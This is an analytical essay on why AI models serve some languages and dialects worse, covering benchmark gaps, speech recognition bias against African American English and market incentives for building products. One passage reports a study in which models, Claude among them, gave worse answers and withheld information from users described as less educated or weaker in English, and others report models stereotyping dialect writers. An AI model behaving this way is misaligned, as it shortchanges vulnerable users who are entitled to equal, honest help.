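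u(l) = performance in l ÷ best possible performance

They then give each language a share of the world's demand, where n(l) is its number of speakers:

d(l) = n(l)^τ ÷ the sum of n^τ over all languages

The overall score is the sum, over all languages, of demand times utility:

M = Σ d(l) × u(l)

A language counts in proportion to its number of speakers if τ is 1, and all languages count equally if τ is 0. Values between 0 and 1 are a compromise.

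The two weightings can favour different products. Suppose that a world has three languages, and that two translation products perform as follows:

| | Speakers | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language | 90 million | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Medium language | 9 million | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Small language | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| M, weighted by speakers (τ = 1) | | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| M, all languages equal (τ = 0) | | 0.40 | 0.63 |

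Product A scores higher if all speakers count equally, while Product B scores higher if all languages do. With τ at 0.5, their scores are almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.67.

For the technology of 2021, the languages that most needed work depended on τ. Weighting by number of speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish first. Technology already served them fairly well, but they have so many speakers that small improvements would bring a large total benefit. A balance between the two weightings put languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba first, because they have many speakers and were poorly served.

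Neither weighting accounts for income, which Blasi and colleagues examined separately. They tested whether the number of research papers on a language is better predicted by how many speakers it has or by the approximate size of those speakers' economies. Economic size was a much better predictor. This is a correlation, and it concerns research rather than products, but it suggests that attention goes to languages with larger economies rather than to those with greater need.

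The measure also depends heavily on which languages the tests cover. In 2021, the standard tests of question answering covered at most 17 languages, so question answering scored very low when all languages counted equally. Tests still cover few of the world's roughly 6,500 languages. With equal weighting, a model that was perfect in all 42 languages of Global-MMLU would score 0.006 out of 1 if the other languages counted as zero.

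### How large the gaps are now

Early chatbots barely worked in some African languages. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its older GPT-3.5 Turbo model scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic on a test of about 500 questions per language. Even in early 2025, the best model in the first round of results on the MMLU-ProX benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 70.3% in English but only 40.1% in Swahili.

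Since then, the gap on exam questions has shrunk a lot. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, gives each Claude model's score in 14 languages as a percentage of its score in English. The table compares the November 2026 figures with those from October 2025. Opus is a large model, Haiku is the cheapest in the range, and Fable 5.2 is the most capable for general use.

| Language | Opus 4 (2025) | Opus 5.5 (2026) | Haiku 3.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Fable 5.2 (2026) |
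|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0 | 99.3 | 94.6 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| Hindi | 96.7 | 99.2 | 80.1 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 98.6 | 72.9 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 98.3 | 64.7 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 96.3 | 46.1 | 87.0 | 98.5 |

The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the older ones come from a different translation of the questions and the newer ones use the highest reasoning setting. But these differences probably don't explain the improvement, which is large and consistent, and was greatest in the languages that had scored lowest.

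The gap persists mainly in cheap models. Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, compared with 1.5% lower for Fable 5.2. A developer who switches to a cheaper model to offset the token premium therefore loses accuracy in Yoruba, and poorer customers are the most likely to end up with such a model. The scores may also slightly overstate the accuracy of all the models in practice, because they were measured at the highest reasoning setting, which a developer on a tight budget is unlikely to pay for.

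Reporting accuracy in another language as a percentage of the English score can make the gap look smaller than it would feel to a user. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and scores 87% of that in Yoruba, it answers about 78% correctly in Yoruba. Someone who relies on it for advice in Yoruba therefore gets more than twice as many wrong answers, about 22% compared with 10% in English.

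Other companies' models show a similar convergence. In *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*, a comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 93 across languages and scores 95 in English. It scores 94 in both Hindi and French. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 92 and scores 95 in English. The leading models in this comparison are from the generation before GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

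An average across languages can hide low accuracy in one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU across 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. If one of those languages were 40 points below the rest, the average would fall by only about one point. The scores also don't show whether the accuracy gap has shrunk for the thousands of languages outside such tests.

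### What translated exams miss

Most of these scores come from exams translated from English, and translation can distort the gap in either direction. A poor translation can make a question confusing or change its answer, so the model loses points for the translator's mistake and the gap looks too large. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which results from machine-translated benchmarks correlated poorly with human judgement. Professionals translated the questions for Anthropic's 2025 scores, which reduces this problem.

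Even when an English exam is translated well, its questions still cover what the original writers thought worth asking, such as US law or European history. A model can answer them in Yoruba using facts it learned in English, so the accuracy gap between the two languages looks smaller than it would on questions that Yoruba speakers would ask. Global-MMLU marks the questions that depend on cultural knowledge, and models rank in a different order on those.

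There is evidence that the progress extends to local knowledge in some languages. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, about a point below its average on Global-MMLU. The ten include Odia and Punjabi as well as Hindi, but all are major languages of one large country. Bengio and colleagues cite much weaker results on Ethiopian culture, so the success in India may not carry over to places with less text online.

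Exams also test mostly reading. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 was about as good at identifying the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating from English or French into African languages was noticeably harder for the models. These models were already old when the report appeared, and newer ones may write better. But the difference between the tasks matters for products, because an app that gives farming or health advice has to write clearly in the user's language as well as understand the question, and a multiple-choice score shows little about how well it writes.

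The evidence on speech is also incomplete. Claude models produce only text, so a developer whose users can't read has to add separate systems to recognise and produce speech, and each can make mistakes. The figures that Blasi and colleagues gathered are from 2021 but give an idea of how uneven this technology has been. Speech synthesis existed for more than 630 languages, far more than any other technology they examined, but for most of those languages its quality was about half that of the best English system. Question answering also varied with how people spoke the same language, and was about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya.

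## African American English: lower accuracy within one language

English has far more training text than any other language, so a shortage of English text cannot explain why models serve some English speakers worse than others. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety with its own consistent rules. Most of its speakers live in the United States, one of the world's richest countries and the home market of many leading AI companies. Speakers may simplify a group of consonants at the end of a word, so "test" sounds like "tes". They may also leave out "is" or "are" where Standard English allows a contraction, as in "she happy".

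### Five speech recognisers in 2020

The best-known measurement of the gap concerns speech. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They compared each system's transcript with a human one and calculated the word error rate:

word error rate = (words wrong + words missed + words added) ÷ words spoken

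The researchers chose 2,141 clips from each group, matched by the speakers' age and gender and by clip length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best (27% and 15%) and Apple's did worst (45% and 23%). If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is considered useless, then 23% of the Black speakers' clips had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

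The recognisers of that time combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model. To find out which part was responsible for the lower accuracy, Koenecke and colleagues first checked vocabulary. Each system's vocabulary included at least 98% of the words that either group used. The researchers had no access to the language models inside the commercial products, so they tested three public ones. On average, these predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

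The public models did have trouble with some dialect grammar. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words under a model, so a higher figure means the model predicts the text less well. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". But such grammar was uncommon in the interviews. In a sample of clips by Black speakers, the average clip had 47 words, with 3.5 dialect features of pronunciation and only 0.5 of grammar.

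Finally, the researchers compared 206 matched short phrases that Black and white speakers said in identical words, such as "and my mother was a". Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, so the difference had to come from the sound.

*Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) attributes the gap to both the speaker's pronunciation and the quality of the recording. The two are hard to separate in the 2020 data. Error rates were highest in Princeville, a rural North Carolina town where speakers used the most dialect features, but the interviews there were also the oldest and were on cassette tape. Rochester, New York, provides better evidence that dialect matters. Black speakers there used few dialect features, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 15% and 18% for white speakers in two parts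 of California.

### Fewer errors, but still a gap

Speech recognisers now make far fewer mistakes with Black speakers. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites an error rate of 11.2% for a Google model on recordings of Black speakers from the archive that Koenecke and colleagues used. Google trained the model on 12 million hours of audio, much of it spontaneous speech from YouTube.

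The gap between groups has been more persistent. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest, which avoids the 2020 study's mismatch between eastern and Californian speakers. Four commercial systems had average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. But the researchers ran these tests in 2022 and had only four speakers per group read word lists, so one unusual speaker could have changed the result.

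*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent comparison, tested nine open models on about 26,500 voice commands from Fair-Speech, a collection that Meta built for such comparisons. All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
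|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Whether the gap has closed depends partly on how one measures it. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B makes the fewest errors for Black speakers, but it makes three times as many for them as for white speakers. A Black user would still be better off with it than with Whisper large-v3, which has almost equal error rates for the two groups. The newest designs, including Qwen3-ASR and Granite, pass the audio to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Ginjala and colleagues tested whether that text, mostly standard English, would widen the racial gap and found that it did not.

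In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) looked for other explanations by comparing speakers in the Fair-Speech data who differed in only one characteristic, such as ethnicity, age, gender or socioeconomic background. The apparent effects of age and gender disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates on all three models tested. Socioeconomic background had no broad effect. At least in these recordings, the accuracy gap follows ethnicity and not income, which matters for the 2021 argument because it moves from groups that models serve badly to "poorer populations".

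Evidence also suggests that larger models alone will not remove the gap. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors from simplified consonants or a missing "is" or "are" did not consistently shrink. A missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than simplified consonants did, while simplified consonants mainly affected the word that contained them. Grammar may therefore matter more than the 2020 study suggested, at least in sentences with a missing "is" or "are".

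Results for other varieties of English are similar. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on regional and second-language accents. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent shrank reliably in only two of eight datasets. The researchers also found that only 12 of the 61 tests reported by the systems' makers took any account of different accents, so a maker could easily release a system without noticing that it had become worse for some speakers.

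Pruning, which removes parts of a trained model so that it needs less computing, can also widen the gap. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), light pruning of Whisper small raised the error rate from 36.3% to 49.1% for Black speakers and from 23.3% to 32.9% for white speakers. The gap grew from 13 to 16 percentage points, although the ratio between the two groups' error rates fell slightly. Ginjala and colleagues reported much lower error rates for the same unpruned model on the same collection, so comparisons within one study are safer than those between studies.

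Makers can narrow the gap by training on more suitable recordings. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers used software to pick out African American English from a large body of audio and fine-tuned a recogniser on those recordings. This reduced errors on the dialect by 7.7% and the disparity with mainstream speech by 38.9%. Howard University and Google have since collected more than 600 hours of African American English. According to JBHE's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition*, researchers at historically Black colleges and universities get the data first, and Google will use it to improve its products. A large company therefore invested in a group that its products served badly, which one would not expect from the 2021 argument.

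### Filters and the dialect they remove

Written African American English makes up only between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open training collections, according to figures from *Data Caricatures* (2025) that Mojarad and Tang cite. Common quality filters also remove it more often than they remove mainstream American English.

Filters against abuse can have the same effect. The simplest kind, a blocklist, removes every page that contains a listed word, regardless of who is speaking or why. Yet some words that are insults from outsiders are ordinary or friendly within a group. A toxicity filter is more flexible. It uses a program trained on labelled examples to score each text, and removes any text above a chosen score. But if the program scores dialect as hostile, the filter can remove harmless text written in that dialect.

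Current language models make this mistake. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models label texts in African American English and Standard American English. Eighteen rated the African American English texts as more toxic on average, and all 19 rated them as more likely to express anger, though that difference was statistically significant for only nine. The average differences were small compared with those for professional tone. Even so, a developer who used such a model to filter toxic text out of training data would tend to remove more of the dialect.

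Suppose that 2% of pages are abusive in both African American English and Standard English, and that a filter catches 90% of the abuse. Suppose it also wrongly removes 10% of harmless pages in African American English and 2% in Standard English. Given 1,000 pages in each variety, the filter would remove 18 abusive pages from each. It would also remove 98 harmless pages in African American English and about 20 in Standard English.

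The maker could raise the score at which the filter removes a page. This would keep some of the harmless pages but also leave in more abuse, some of it aimed at Black people. A model that learns from that abuse may repeat it to speakers of the dialect. The maker could instead leave the training text unfiltered and filter the model's answers. The model would then learn more of the dialect, but the filter could still block harmless answers written in it. A filter can let through more dialect without letting through more abuse only if it gets better at telling the two apart, which requires labelled examples from people who know the dialect.

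### Reward models and fine-tuning

After the main training run, many makers use human preferences to fine-tune a model. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. A common formula for the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

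The maker then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. If two answers are equally good but the reward model scores the one in dialect half a point lower, it will predict that raters choose that answer 38% of the time instead of 50%. Training will then push the language model away from the dialect.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 popular reward models on African American English and mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the results of that study: the models' accuracy in predicting preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English, and they often preferred mainstream English and steered conversations toward it. The 4% loss is modest, and being answered in Standard English isn't necessarily a disadvantage, since a dialect speaker may understand the answer perfectly well and even prefer it. The larger risk is that a language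 model will learn less about what dialect speakers find helpful if its reward model handles the dialect poorly.

Fine-tuning can also favour one variety because most of the examples are in it. Chang and colleagues cite research in which speech recognisers trained only on African American English did 18.6% better on it than recognisers trained on both that dialect and mainstream English. In their own tests, they took four models that had already learned from large amounts of unlabelled audio and fine-tuned them on 100 hours of audiobooks, mostly in mainstream English. Compared with a model that lacked the earlier training, these models made 51% fewer errors on mainstream speech but only 41% fewer on African American English.

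### Judgments about the writer

A model can understand a dialect and still treat its speakers differently, as Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that models in their study made fairly positive statements about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but produced negative stereotypes when only the dialect suggested the writer's race. The contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That training seems to have improved what models say openly about race without removing their prejudice against the dialect.

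Newer models show the same prejudice. The 2026 study of text labelling tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone, and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 models. Sixteen models rated the writers as less intelligent, and the difference was significant for 11. The lower ratings for professional tone might partly reflect what employers expect, but dialect is not evidence of intelligence.

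*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extended this work to Nigeria. Ten models associated text in both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than text with the same meaning in Standard American English. The models did not consistently penalize Nigerian Standard English, although its speakers share a nationality and race with speakers of Pidgin. This suggests that the models respond to a variety's prestige as well as to the race or nationality of its speakers.

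These studies measure associations and ratings, not who gets loans or jobs. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still need to test how such bias affects real decisions. An employer may combine a model's rating with other information, or not use a model to rate applicants at all.

There is also evidence that models give some users worse answers to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) gave models descriptions of the person asking. All the models performed worse to some degree when the user was described as having less education or weaker English. Performance dropped most for users with both disadvantages, and Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. For users from outside the United States, the difference was much smaller if they had more formal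 education. The paper suggests that human raters' prejudices may have entered the models through preference training, but it does not establish this. Real users rarely describe their education to a chatbot, and the models of 2024 are now old, so the size of the effect in current use is uncertain.

### A product that hid good teaching

A developer building an application in English rarely has to choose between speakers of Standard and African American English, because one product can serve both. An accuracy gap is therefore more likely to give some users a worse product than to leave them without one. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria*, examined such a gap in a tool for mathematics tutors who work for a non-profit organisation serving mostly low-income schools in the United States.

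The tool works in three steps. The Whisper recogniser turns a recorded lesson into text. A language model that the researchers trained then looks for six useful teaching techniques, such as asking a student to explain their reasoning. Finally, the tutor sees how often they used each technique. The researchers ran the first two steps on 88 sessions by 34 Black and white tutors, then repeated the second step with human transcripts of the same sessions.

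Whisper was less accurate for the Black tutors, probably because of differences in how their speech sounded. The second model then identified their teaching techniques less accurately. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors on this measure with the human transcripts, but not with Whisper's. Fine-tuning Whisper on Black speakers' speech reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

This study shows each step from wrong words to a wrong assessment, though only for a small number of tutors. It doesn't show that anyone lost income. The organisation uses the feedback to help tutors improve, not to evaluate them, and human coaches also review the recordings. The errors could cost Black tutors money if another employer used the same scores to decide pay or promotion, but this is an inference.

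The evidence on medical transcription is less complete. *Decoding disparities* tested four recognisers on nurses' conversations with Black and white patients receiving care at home. The most accurate system overall averaged an error rate of 59%, and 86% for utterances of fewer than five words, partly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker. These error rates are too high for a clinic to rely on the transcripts for patients of any race. The effect of a racial gap on treatment would also depend on whether a nurse checks the transcript.

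The harm in job interviews is mostly inferred. Koenecke and colleagues warned that employers' software could disadvantage Black applicants by misunderstanding their answers, and Chang and colleagues say that recognition errors may lower applicants' language scores. Both warnings are plausible given the measured error rates and lower hireability ratings, but neither study followed applicants through a hiring process. The effect on users is better documented. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered", and some people change how they speak so that the software will understand them. Word error rates don't measure this effort, and the changed speech can make a product appear to work better for these users than it does with their normal speech.

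## Medicines, groceries and seeds: how market size steers what gets built

A mathematics tutor who speaks African American English gets the same software as her colleagues, though it may work less well for her. But developers decide separately whether to support each language, so a farmer who speaks only Oromo may get no software at all. According to the 2021 argument, developers will choose the groups that models already serve well. Economists have measured how firms make similar choices about medicines, groceries and seeds, which gives firmer evidence than the short history of AI products.

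### When a product is worth building

A firm that wants to make a profit will build a product if it expects to earn more than the product costs to create:

users × margin per user × chance that the product works > fixed cost

The margin is what remains of a user's payment after running costs. These include the cost of tokens, which is higher in a language with a token premium. The fixed cost is what the firm spends before the first user arrives.

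Small differences in a model's accuracy become larger differences in how often a product works when a task has several steps. Suppose an application has to understand a spoken question, work out what the user needs, look up the facts, draft advice and translate it into the user's language. A mistake at any step spoils the result. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 85% per step, that falls to 44%. These illustrative figures assume that mistakes at different steps are unrelated and that nobody catches them.

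The table adds invented figures for money. It shows how many users a developer needs to recover a fixed cost of $100,000.

| Group | Margin per user | Accuracy per step | Tasks completed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, well served | $10 | 95% | 77% | 12,900 |
| Richer, badly served | $10 | 85% | 44% | 22,500 |
| Poorer, well served | $2 | 95% | 77% | 64,600 |
| Poorer, badly served | $2 | 85% | 44% | 112,700 |

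In this example, lower accuracy raises the number of users needed by about three-quarters, while a lower margin multiplies it by five. A developer who avoids a poor group may therefore be responding mainly to the group's low income, even if the model's mistakes are more visible.

The loss of accuracy in Yoruba also depends on the model. If each step lost as much accuracy in Yoruba as Anthropic's models lose on exam questions, a multi-step task that succeeds 77% of the time in English would succeed in Yoruba 72% of the time with Fable 5.2, but only 39% with the cheaper Haiku 5.5.

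A group can also satisfy the condition and still get nothing. A small firm with one team can't build every product that would be profitable, so it starts with the most profitable ones.

### New drugs for an ageing population

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, start from a similar condition. In their model, firms add research on a type of drug until another dollar of research brings in, on average, only one dollar. New drugs of that type then appear at this rate:

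n = max(δ × π − r, 0)

Here δ is the rate of discoveries per dollar of research, π is the profit from owning the best drug of its type, and r is the interest rate. The profit is proportional to the total income of the people who need the drug, so a disease with a million poor patients attracts less research than one with a million rich patients. If δ × π is less than r, nobody does the research. A dollar of research yields fewer discoveries where the science is harder, so δ plays a role similar to accuracy in the AI case.

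A simple correlation between market size and new drugs would prove little, because a good drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn therefore used a change that drug companies did not cause, the ageing of the US population. For each of 33 types of drug, they calculated a potential market:

potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the drug type × total income of the age group)

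They held the spending shares fixed, so the potential market changed only as age groups gained or lost income. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew.

The researchers compared these changes with the drugs that US regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1% larger potential market led to about 3.8% more new non-generic drugs, and about 3.5% more drugs with an entirely new active ingredient. Actual use of a type of drug grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in its potential market, which makes these large effects more plausible. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual market size.

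The result also makes sense given development costs. By their rough calculation, one more drug appeared for each 2.5% increase in the size of a market. That increase was worth about $1.5 billion over a drug's typical 15-year life, compared with about $800 million to develop one.

Some of the estimates are sensitive to how the drugs are weighted and which ones are included. If every type of drug counts equally, instead of in proportion to spending, the effect on non-generic drugs falls to 1.8% and is no longer statistically significant. Leaving out antibiotics lowers it to 1.7%. The effect on drugs with new ingredients stays large in both cases, but without antibiotics it also stops being statistically significant.

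A later paper, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, found a much smaller effect: 1% more potential spending on a class of diseases leads to about 0.25% more new drugs. The difference matters most for small markets. If new products rise in proportion to market size, a market a tenth as large gets a tenth as many. By the later estimate, it gets 56% as many (0.1^0.25). Both studies support the claim that firms develop more products for larger markets, but only the first suggests that they develop very few for people with little money to spend.

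Market size also seems to affect which drugs firms develop more than how many they develop in total. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for changes common to all types of drug, the estimated increase in new drugs from a 1% larger market fell from 3.8% to 0.2%, though other trends may explain part of the drop. If AI developers behave the same way, growth in a rich market could draw effort away from other groups instead of increasing total effort.

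Basic science may follow different incentives from product development. Medicare Part D, a US programme that pays for older people's prescriptions, enlarged the market for the drugs they use. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no effect of this larger market on biomedical research in the following decade. Academic research on a language might similarly continue without a profitable market, but someone would still have to turn it into a product.

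Governments can make a small market worth serving. Acemoglu and Linn cite Finkelstein, who found that firms began more clinical trials of vaccines after US policies made those vaccines more profitable. They also cite Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, who found that deaths from rare diseases fell relative to other deaths after the Orphan Drug Act gave firms incentives to develop drugs for those diseases.

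### Cheaper groceries for richer households

Firms that compete for a growing market also lower its prices. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2019) used barcode data from about 50,000 US households to study groceries, toiletries and other everyday goods between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose by 1.87% a year for the poorest fifth of households and by 1.21% for the richest fifth. At those rates, a basket that cost each group $100 in 2004 would have cost the poorest households $123 in 2015 and the richest $114.

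Including the benefit of a wider choice of products raises the gap from 0.66 to 0.88 percentage points a year. New products made up close to 10% of the richest households' spending on these goods and about 8% of the poorest households'. The barcode data cover only a small part of what people buy. Across all spending, including housing and health care, the gap was about 0.37 points a year, although the data on all spending use broader categories and may miss some of the difference.

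Jaravel attributes the gap to growth in the number and incomes of rich households. They spent more on premium goods, so firms introduced more premium products, and competition pushed down the prices of those already on sale. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015.

To test whether demand caused the price changes, he divided households into 7,326 groups by age, education, race, state and whether they had children. He recorded what each group bought at the start of the period, then used changes in the groups' sizes to predict which products would gain customers. For each additional percentage point of growth in demand, a product's inflation rate was 0.42 percentage points lower. Smaller profit margins explained at least half of this effect. Changes in the distribution of income could account for about half of the gap in inflation between rich and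 poor households.

Jaravel's result is part of a feedback loop between inequality and innovation. When the rich have more to spend, firms create more products for them, and the resulting competition lowers the prices they pay. Inequality in what people can buy therefore grows faster than inequality in their incomes. Jaravel measured one round of this feedback. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how much of the savings from lower prices richer households spend on additional premium goods.

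The loop also affected people who didn't buy the new products. Cheaper organic food held down the official food price index, which determines how fast food stamp benefits rise, so benefits grew more slowly even though most recipients don't buy organic food.

This loop doesn't depend on products working better for some groups than for others, since groceries such as tinned soup work equally well for everyone. If AI developers follow spending as these firms did, richer users will get more products and lower prices even if models become equally accurate for all groups.

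However, Jaravel also found that growth in demand lowered prices, while market size alone did not. A poor group whose use of AI is growing quickly might therefore attract developers before it becomes a large source of revenue.

Economists such as Schumpeter and Hayek were more hopeful, believing that new products start with the rich and later reach everyone, as cars did. Jaravel's data show that this doesn't always happen, because rich and poor often buy different goods. Language models may fit Schumpeter and Hayek's view better. The gap between English and Yoruba scores was smaller for Anthropic's cheap model of late 2026 than for the company's large model a year earlier.

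### Seeds for other countries' pests

A drug developed for Americans will usually work for a Kenyan with the same disease, but how well a seed works depends much more on where it is planted. A maize variety that resists an American beetle offers little protection against an African moth whose larvae bore into the stem. Language models are more like seeds than drugs, because they also work less well for people their makers did not have in mind.

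Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, combined data on new plant varieties, patents, farm output, and where crop pests and diseases occur. They found that innovation concentrates on conditions in the leading countries. Places whose pests and diseases differ more from those in the leading countries receive less technology and have lower farm output. Pests are useful for such a study because seed companies have little control over where pests live, although trade and farming practices can spread them.

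Moscona and Sastry used these results in an economic model and estimated that badly suited technology explains 15–20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries, a large share for a single cause. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the finding that farms produce less where pests differ.

Of the three cases, only this one traces the harm through to poor countries' output. It also suggests that a new technological leader could help countries with similar conditions. Sarvam's tokenizer is a possible example from AI, since it splits Santali into far fewer tokens than OpenAI's does. But languages differ from pests because, while a farmer can't choose which insects to have, many speakers of a low-resource language can switch to a larger one, with some effort and some loss of understanding.

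### One model, many languages

A seed company has to breed a new variety for each set of pests, but a developer can offer the same application in many languages. Once the application exists, the decision to add one more language depends on a smaller sum:

users in the language × margin per user × chance that it works > cost of adding the language

Supporting a language can cost almost nothing if the underlying model already handles it well. Relatively few languages would also reach most people. *Babel* (2025) describes an open model for 25 languages, chosen by number of speakers, that together cover about 7 billion people, or more than 90% of the world's population. According to the paper, other developers favour languages with plenty of text, often those of rich countries. French and German get more attention than Bengali, which has about three times as many native speakers as either.

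The remaining tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, speaks thousands of languages. When a developer has to pay a cost again for each language, few of these languages have enough users to cover much of it.

AI coding tools can lower the cost of creating the application itself. If they cut the fixed cost in the earlier example from $100,000 to $20,000, the poorer, badly served group would need 22,500 users instead of 112,700. The richer, badly served group needed 22,500 at the original fixed cost.

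Coding tools do much less to reduce the costs of data, speech and testing. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers and subject specialists about eight non-profit AI services, most of them in India and Africa. One service assesses how well children read aloud in Hindi and Marathi. Existing speech recognisers, designed for adults, did badly with children, so the organisation behind the service collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, and 2,900 volunteers helped to label samples. The team first recorded with noise-cancelling microphones, but the resulting model failed in noisy surroundings, so they had to record again. The recordings cost more than the code even though Hindi is one of the world's largest languages.

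Safety testing adds to the cost. One developer told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that a model's protections against dangerous requests can fail in other languages, and that cultural differences and metaphors make messages about suicide harder to detect. Ready-made tests are also harder to find. When MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, described its safety benchmark in *AILuminate* (2025), it was still working with Masakhane, a grassroots organisation for research on African languages, to find out which of those languages were ready for a future version.

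Rapid progress can also make it sensible to wait. A firm that pays to improve a model's Hausa this year may find that next year's general model is just as good, and that its competitors got the improvement for free. The team behind PROMPTS, a health service for mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, trained its own model anyway. One of its developers reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mothers might not get answers to their questions during a year of waiting. A charity can act for that reason, but a firm has to consider mainly the revenue it would lose by waiting.

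General models might discourage work on particular languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* reports that investment in community projects has fallen because people consider the large companies' multilingual products good enough. If those products handle a language badly, its speakers could have neither a good general model nor a specialised one.

### Which languages AI products cover

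A list of supported languages is a weak guide to what a product can do. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) distinguishes between the languages a model lists when asked, those in which it can produce recognisable text, and those in which it can reliably perform useful tasks. The three can differ sharply, so a company can announce support for a language at launch before the product is much use in it.

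Even official lists of supported languages, which are a generous measure of coverage, have included few African ones. People in Africa speak 1,500 to 2,000 languages, but in June 2024 the translation tools with the most languages covered fewer than 50 of them, according to *Amplify Initiative* (2025). *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft have started to develop AI applications in major African languages, but that very few are available. It also reports that companies charge the same prices across developing countries, and that these are high for local incomes. High prices may help to keep coverage low, because a developer gains little from adding a language if few of its speakers are paying customers.

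The eight services that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied are free to users, so differences in what users can pay can't directly explain which languages the services offer. Model quality still affected the choice. FarmerChat, a farming adviser, works in two zones of Ethiopia, one where people use Amharic and one where they use Oromo. Most models had some support for Amharic and none for Oromo, and the service lists only Amharic among its languages. VetBot, an adviser for livestock owners in India, had trouble with Tamil dialect words, such as different words for "fever". Its developers added the words to the model's instructions one by one until there were too many, then asked farmers to use standard Tamil.

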